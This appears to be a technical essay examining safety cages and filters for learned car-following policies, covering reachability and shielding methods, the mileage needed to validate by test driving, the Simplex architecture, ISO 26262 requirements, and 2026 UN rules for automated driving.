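The experiments used a simulated robot car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In one task it had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. The researchers compared two filters:

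- The *value-based* filter used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the robot could come to a stop.

Over five training runs, the rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than plain SAC or a constrained learning method. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones, and the rollout-based filter gave a clearly higher reward on the circle task.

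The rollout-based filter works because the pillars and walls never move, so a robot that has stopped is safe, but a car stopped in a highway lane is not. The violation counts also exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each task.

### Does a hand-tuned cage qualify?

The Surrey cage meets neither condition. It is too lax when there is a stationary car ahead on a slippery road, because it starts braking only after a collision has become inevitable. The guarantee of safe training therefore doesn't apply to traffic that can stop in the lane.

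The cage is much too strict in ordinary following. In the Surrey training traffic, the lead car could at worst brake at 6 m/s² down to 17 m/s. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.4, and the following car immediately brakes as hard as it can, the gap shrinks by about 7.5 metres. A perfect filter for this simulator would let the car follow at little more than that distance, while the cage forbids acceleration at gaps below 48 metres.

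This strictness need not reduce reward. A safe filter loses no reward if it leaves the actions of one optimal policy unchanged in the states that policy reaches, which is a weaker requirement than the theorem's second condition. With the Surrey target of two seconds, the cage would hardly affect the best policy in steady traffic, but with a target of 1.2 seconds it would forbid the best policy.

The paper advises designers to use the most permissive safety filter available. For a real car, this is good advice only if the model includes everything that other drivers might do, because some of the cage's strictness protects against what the model leaves out. In the simulator, a following distance of 7.5 metres at 108 km/h is safe because no lead car brakes harder than 6 m/s² or hits something.

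### Computed thresholds and their price

Instead of tuning thresholds by hand, engineers can compute them. The available methods differ in what they need and in how readable the result is:

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned cage | Judgement and test drives | None | A few thresholds |
| Exact reachability analysis | Equations of motion and limits on other drivers | Holds if the model does | A formula in simple cases, otherwise a large table |
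| Learned reachability filter | A simulator and long training | None by itself | A neural network |
| Shield from a probabilistic model | A hand-written model | Holds if the model does | Readable model, large table of risks |
| Robust shield from data | Many samples of every action in every state | Holds with a stated confidence | Large table |
| Adaptive shield | Known possible outcomes and ongoing experience | Depends on how it estimates the odds | A table that changes |

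Exact reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to find every state that leads to one. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the standard method cannot handle more than six continuous quantities. An exact calculation is feasible for the Surrey task, because car following needs only the gap and the two speeds, plus friction if it is included. A lane change among four other cars exceeds the limit, because their positions and speeds along the road alone make eight quantities.

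Neural networks can handle more than rules can, but they reintroduce the need for tuning. The paper's value-based filter needed a safety threshold for each task, and the researchers tried several values before choosing 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other.

A shield built from a probabilistic model calculates, for each state and action, the probability of an accident if the vehicle acts as safely as possible afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer say that building the model is a main barrier because it takes expertise that many reinforcement learning researchers lack. Their software connects shields to common training programs and writes the model automatically, but only for their own grid worlds. One of their examples blocks actions with more than a 5% risk of an accident within 15 steps. At 25 steps per second, 15 steps would cover 0.6 seconds of driving, while stopping from 30 m/s on a slippery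 road takes almost eight seconds.

If the probabilities are unknown, they can be estimated from samples, but a plain estimate is risky. Suppose a car ahead brakes hard in none of 100 recorded cases. The plain estimate is 0%, but a 95% confidence interval reaches 3.6%. After 1,000 cases without hard braking, the upper limit is 0.37%. Consider an action that is unsafe if the car ahead brakes hard. A shield that tolerates a 1% risk and uses the upper limit would block this action after 100 cases but allow it after 1,000.

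Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. They prove that the shield is safe whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities, and that it becomes nearly as permissive as possible with more data. In tests on three small simulated tasks, each in two versions, shields based on plain estimates often broke the required safety level when data were limited. The robust shields met that level but earned less reward, and some could not be built when there were too few samples.

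The method used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so most of the data must come from a simulator. Data alone also can't rule out an event that has never occurred, so the designer must either list the possible outcomes in advance or assume a minimum probability for each.

Adaptive shields learn while the policy trains. This avoids a separate data collection, but the optimality theorem assumes a fixed filter. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the first update, after 1,000 episodes, temporarily reduced the reward in three of the five worlds because the policy suddenly faced different restrictions. More frequent updates didn't reliably help. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the average reward from 57 to 79 in one world and lowered it from 5 to −11 in another. Recomputing the model and the shield took the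 most computation of any part of the method.

For single-lane following, engineers may be able to compute the thresholds and still keep the rules readable. They could use reachability analysis offline to find the states in which the two-rule cage brakes too late, then replace the fixed TTC limits with a stopping distance that depends on closing speed and friction. The rule would still fit on one line, but the car would need a reliable estimate of the road's friction while driving. Without one, it would have to assume the road was slippery.

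## Does a cage make a learned driving policy easier to validate?

A safety cage can make a learned driving policy easier to validate, but only if it stays active in the finished car. Engineers can check a few written rules much more thoroughly than a neural network. If those rules can keep the car safe whatever the network outputs, most of the safety argument can rest on them. If engineers remove the cage after training, they have to validate the network by other means.

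Readable rules help more with verification than with validation. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, for example that the cage always applies at least 40% braking at a headway of 1.2 seconds. *Validation* means showing that the system is safe enough for real traffic, which depends on whether 40% is the right amount.

### Why test driving is not enough

Engineers normally check safety-critical car software by reviewing its source code and running tests that cover every branch. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) point out that ISO 26262 requires such techniques, but that they don't work for neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and even reading them all wouldn't tell an engineer when the car will brake.

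The full-size Surrey network is far smaller, with about 9,700 weights based on the layer sizes that Kuutti and colleagues give. Their cage has six thresholds and four sloping lines. Its two rules have four ranges each, which makes 16 combinations, three of which can't occur unless the car ahead is reversing. A few dozen tests could cover all the combinations, including the case in which the gap is growing.

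The obvious alternative for a network is to drive the car until its record is good enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far that would be. If a car has a probability *F* of failing in any given mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is no higher than *F*, the car must therefore drive

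$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

miles without failing. At 95% confidence this is about 3/*F*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so matching that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less severe events and for stricter questions:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
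|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Smaller improvements take more driving to detect, and the distance rises to 215 billion miles for a car that is only 5% safer than human drivers.

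A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. Fleets can be much larger now, and 2,500 cars would need six months for the 275 million miles but still about two decades for the 11 billion. The miles also count only for the software that drove them, so developers would have to restart the count every time they retrained the network. Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that, strictly speaking, developers can't change the system during such a test.

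The same formula shows that ten hours of driving can establish little. At the average speed in the Surrey tests, ten hours is about 650 miles. Driving that far without a collision rules out a crash rate above one in roughly 220 miles, at 95% confidence. Human drivers have one reported crash in about 526,000 miles, a rate about 2,400 times lower than that limit. The comparison slightly disadvantages the policy because the tests contained about one emergency an hour, but that can hardly make up for so large a difference.

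Simulation can cover the distance. At 65 miles per hour, 1.6 million miles takes about 25,000 hours, which many computers could simulate in parallel. However, the result applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic includes the situations in which real cars crash. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, among other methods, to supplement road tests, and expect some uncertainty to remain when the first cars go on sale.

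### Moving the proof from the network to the cage

A cage offers a way around both problems. The argument has four steps:

1. The network may propose any command at all.
2. The cage checks every command before the car carries it out, and can replace it.
3. In every state that the car can reach with the cage on, the cage has a command available that keeps the car safe.
4. The car therefore stays safe whatever the network proposes.

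Engineers have to prove steps 2 and 3, which are about the cage, the car and the traffic, and they can do so without knowing the network's weights.

This reasoning is older than safety cages for cars. Lui Sha set it out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which describes the *Simplex architecture*. A sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly checked one takes over when necessary. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items without adding, deleting or changing any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output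 is always correct, even if the fast program has many errors.

Sorting is an easy case because checking the answer takes much less work than finding it. Nobody can check in the same way whether 30% accelerator is the correct command. For vehicles and other physical systems, Sha therefore proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could not, the system rejects the command.

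Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Kuutti and colleagues apply this reasoning to their cage in the 2019 paper, writing that engineers can relax the validation requirements for the network if they can validate the cage "with high assurance". They also expect the cage to give an idea of the car's worst-case performance. A simple experiment could test this by replacing the network with a program that always presses the accelerator fully and checking whether the cage still prevents every crash. If it does, the network's failure to brake is unlikely to cause a crash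 in the same traffic. The Surrey papers report no such test.

If the argument holds, it also removes much of the work of validating updates. The sorting system remains correct with any new sorting program, and a proof about a cage would likewise remain valid after developers retrained the network. They would need new evidence only about comfort and any danger that the cage doesn't cover.

### Splitting a safety requirement

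A similar argument can be made under ISO 26262, which rates each hazardous event by how often the situation occurs (E0 to E4), how badly it can injure people (S0 to S3) and how hard it is for a driver to control (C0 to C3). Schildbach explains that the sum of the three ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and a sum of 7 gives ASIL A, the least strict.

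Suppose the hazardous event is that the car fails to brake for a slower vehicle on a highway. Following other cars is very common (E4), a crash can kill (S3) and a driverless car has nobody to step in (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the requirement to brake gets ASIL D. If a driver could usually control the hazard (C2), the requirement would get ASIL C.

The standard allows engineers to divide such a requirement between two components and develop one of them less strictly. Heckemann and colleagues proposed cages for cars in 2011 with this division in mind. According to Borg and colleagues, Heckemann's group argued that developers could build the complex driving function under ordinary quality management and apply a higher ASIL to the much simpler cage.

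According to Schildbach, this division works only if the components are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement by itself. Nobody can show that an uninterpretable network meets the requirement, so in practice the cage has to meet it alone.

Even a cage that meets ASIL D may be unsafe, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designer intended. When the Surrey cage brakes too late for a stationary car on a slippery road, it is working as designed, but the design is inadequate. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, explain that a second standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. Reading the cage's code can rule out many malfunctions, but deciding whether 1.6 seconds is enough still takes physics and traffic data.

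### What the argument takes for granted

The argument works only if the rules cover every dangerous command. Schildbach warns that the requirements for an automated vehicle can multiply endlessly, and suggests restricting the vehicle to well-defined environments. Borg and colleagues cite a NASA report on adaptive aircraft systems, according to which the hardest part of certification is getting a complete set of requirements.

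The Surrey cage leaves a gap even in its own narrow task because it sets a minimum for braking but no maximum. If the network brakes fully on an empty road with a truck close behind, the cage leaves the command unchanged. Even if engineers fully verified the two rules, they would still have to validate the network against needless braking. They could close this gap by limiting how hard the network may brake when neither rule requires it, but the car would then lose the benefit of a network that reacts earlier than the rules.

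The argument also assumes that the cage's measurements are right. A proof about the rules starts from the measured headway, and the car can crash if the true headway is shorter. If engineers know the maximum error, they can build it into the rule. For example, if the measured gap is 36 metres and the error is at most 2 metres, the cage can calculate with 34 metres. At 30 m/s, this raises the minimum braking from 40% to 43%. However, no margin helps if the sensors fail to detect the other car.

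Errors are most dangerous when they affect both the network and the cage. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the cage fails to correct one in 1,000 of these. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor error that also makes the cage fail, one gets through about every 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

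The Surrey design doesn't protect against this, because the network and the cage use the same headway and relative speed. These values are exact in the simulator, so the experiments couldn't reveal the problem. The 2019 retraining also taught the network to copy the cage's minimum braking, so both may brake too gently wherever that minimum is too low.

The cage's software must also be independent of the network's. Sha requires that faults in the complex program can't corrupt the simple one and that the simple one always runs on time. A cage that checks 25 commands a second must therefore finish each check within 40 milliseconds, even if the network is overloading the processor. Schildbach explains that if both run on the same control unit without such protection, ISO 26262 requires all the software on the unit to meet the highest ASIL of any part. The network would then need to meet ASIL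 D, which the cage was meant to make unnecessary. To avoid this, engineers can give the cage protected memory and a watchdog that guarantees its running time, or put it on a separate unit.

A cage also needs a safe command to be available at all times. Schildbach observes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function has switched off. This works for driver assistance, where the driver can carry on driving, but a driverless car has to keep going or bring itself to a safe stop. The Surrey cage can only brake, and it has no rule for reaching the hard shoulder.

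Finally, the cage must rarely intervene without need. Nothing in the car can overrule the cage when it brakes, so a false alarm makes the car brake. The cage therefore has to meet this safety requirement by itself, and doing so makes it harder to brake in time. In the 2019 study, the full-size network drove for ten hours without an intervention, which Kuutti and colleagues present as evidence that the cage doesn't interfere with good driving. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that result rules out only a rate above one intervention in about 3.3 hours.

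### Removing the cage after training

None of this applies once the cage is gone. The car no longer has a component that can override the network, so step 2 of the argument fails. The two ways of using a cage lead to different validation tasks:

| | Cage stays on | Cage used only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the safety argument | Rules, sensors and backup action | The network |
| What test drives of the network establish | How often it needs the cage, and dangers the rules leave out | Most of the safety evidence |
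| After retraining the network | Proof about the cage remains valid | Safety tests start again |
| Use of logged interventions | Finding needless or late braking | Choosing what to test |

ISO 26262 offers few other ways to validate the network. In exceptional cases, a manufacturer may skip the standard's development process for a component with a long record in the field. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives a limit of one incident per billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without an incident.

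The 2021 Surrey paper's claim about traditional verification and validation can hold only for a car that keeps its cage and meets the conditions above. The paper reports no verification of the cage, and its driving tests without the cage are irrelevant to the claim. The 2019 study provides better support because its tests had the cage on and recorded no collisions, though they lasted only ten hours for each network.

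A cage can still help engineers test a network that will drive without it. Every intervention marks a state in which the network braked less than the rules require. Engineers can recreate that state, vary the gap, the speeds and the friction, and run the network alone. The *dependability cage*, a related design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, includes this step. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe its original form, in which one monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour against its safety requirements and another checks whether anyone tested the current situation during development. The results from both go into a database, which developers use to write better tests and collect better training data.

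The log of the cage's interventions can be misleading if it comes from early training, when the network proposed almost any action. It should come from the finished network driving with the cage on. Even then the log may be empty, as it was for the full-size network in 2019, and engineers would have to search for weaknesses in another way, such as by using an adversary.

For a small enough network, the cage's rules can also serve as a specification. The small network in the 2021 study has four inputs, about 300 weights and no memory of earlier time steps. With 100 values for each input, there are 100 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could calculate the network's command for all of them within minutes. It could then list every combination for which the network brakes less than the cage would. This would test what the network has learned from the cage far more thoroughly than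 ten hours of driving.

The method has limits. The full-size network has a memory, so its command also depends on what happened before, and a network that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs to check. Agreement with the cage proves only that the network follows the cage's rules, including those that make the car brake too late. Still, the method shows that a network can sometimes be checked even if people can't read how it works, and that the case for a cage is weakest for the small networks on which the Surrey researchers tested it.

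### What engineers have tried

The recommendation to use cages for neural networks in cars has support from industry. Borg and colleagues reviewed the research on verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems and held six workshops with engineers in Sweden, as part of the SMILE project, which included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. They concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks, and they recommended safety cages, testing in simulation and learning from the aerospace industry. These recommendations are based on the literature and the judgement of experienced engineers, not on a trial that compared the work of validating a car with and without a cage.

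The workshops focused on perception, and their main example was a camera that detects animals on the road. The participants wanted the camera to detect every animal without false alarms, since needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. The second project, described in Vinnova's *SMILE II* (2020), ran from 2017 to 2019 and developed cages for this kind of perception system. These cages help determine whether a car can rely on its perception network's output, rather than limiting the braking command.

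Such a cage addresses the weakest assumption of the Surrey design, that the measurements are right. The project members built two demonstrators that take camera images as input, one of which used two different cage concepts in a simulator. They report that the software ran on a PC and needed more work before it could run on automotive hardware. They also write that people at Volvo considered the approach promising for a problem that was still unsolved.

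SMIRK, a later Swedish system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, uses both kinds of cage. According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, it combines written rules that check whether a detection is physically plausible with an anomaly detector that looks for camera images unlike the training data. But the anomaly detector is itself machine-learned, so part of the cage is as hard to read as the network it supervises, and engineers have to validate that part in some other way.

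Aniculaesei and colleagues chose a simpler check for their *connected dependability cage*, which they built for an automated parcel-delivery van. The van must not hit a stationary obstacle, and it may drive only while the camera provides valid images. The cage uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that covers its braking path, and laser scanners detect whether anything is in that zone. The cage treats a camera image as invalid if its sharpness is below a threshold.

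This design meets some of the premises better than the Surrey cage does. The zone follows the braking path, whereas the Surrey rules use fixed times, and the laser scanners don't share the camera's weaknesses. A *state machine*, a program with a fixed list of modes and permitted changes, switches between driving modes. The researchers built it with tools that support verification. They tested the system with a model car in the laboratory and a full-size vehicle on a test track.

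The two requirements still leave out a lot. The collision rule covers only stationary obstacles, and a network can misinterpret even a sharp image. When the van breaks either requirement, the cage triggers an emergency stop, and only a human safety driver, in the van or at a remote control centre, can release the brake. This is acceptable for a slow van on a quiet street, but a car on a highway would need a better fallback than stopping in its lane and waiting.

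*Certified Control*, which Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe, comes closer to Sha's sorting example. The main controller has to send evidence with each command, such as laser measurements that show a clear path, and a monitor blocks the command if the evidence is insufficient. The monitor can be simple because the main controller does the difficult work of finding the evidence. The designers proved by hand that their check of the laser data is correct. A cage for car following could likewise require the network's perception system to supply the measurements behind any report that the lane is free, so that the cage would no longer treat a missed vehicle as an empty road.

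### Standards, regulation and industry practice in 2026

Regulators have moved towards judging the whole argument for a vehicle's safety. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, are for countries with different vehicle certification systems. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

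Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and they must show that their simulators are credible. They must also monitor the vehicles in use, report on their performance and equip them to record safety-relevant data. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely do all of the driving. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

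A co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said they rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick, calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

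A safety cage probably won't get a manufacturer's car approved by itself. It would be one part of the safety case, and the manufacturer would need evidence for each claim about which hazards the rules cover, how the sensors fail, and what the car does when braking isn't enough. A manufacturer that used the cage only in training would have to show that the network is safe without it.

A cage that stays on after deployment helps manufacturers meet their duty to monitor vehicles in use. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs a long time to measure their rate, but the cage intervenes more often, and a car can record each intervention. If interventions rise after a software update, the manufacturer could investigate before anyone is hurt. However, a low count doesn't prove that the network is safe, because failures that the rules don't cover would trigger no interventions.

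It is still unclear how strictly authorities will examine such arguments. The forum's working party was due to receive revised guidance in September 2026 on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and the drafting group plans at least two more rounds of amendments.

Industry standards have moved in a similar direction. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. These add to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a manufacturer now has to consider malfunctions, inadequate functions and weaknesses specific to machine learning together.

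Some production cars already combine a learned driving policy with conventional software. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that its driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end neural network with a parallel "classical" safety stack. This resembles, on a much larger scale, the arrangement that Heckemann and colleagues proposed. But the CLA's system assists a human driver, who remains responsible and can take over. In a driverless car, the safety software would also have to handle the emergencies that the driver handles in the CLA.
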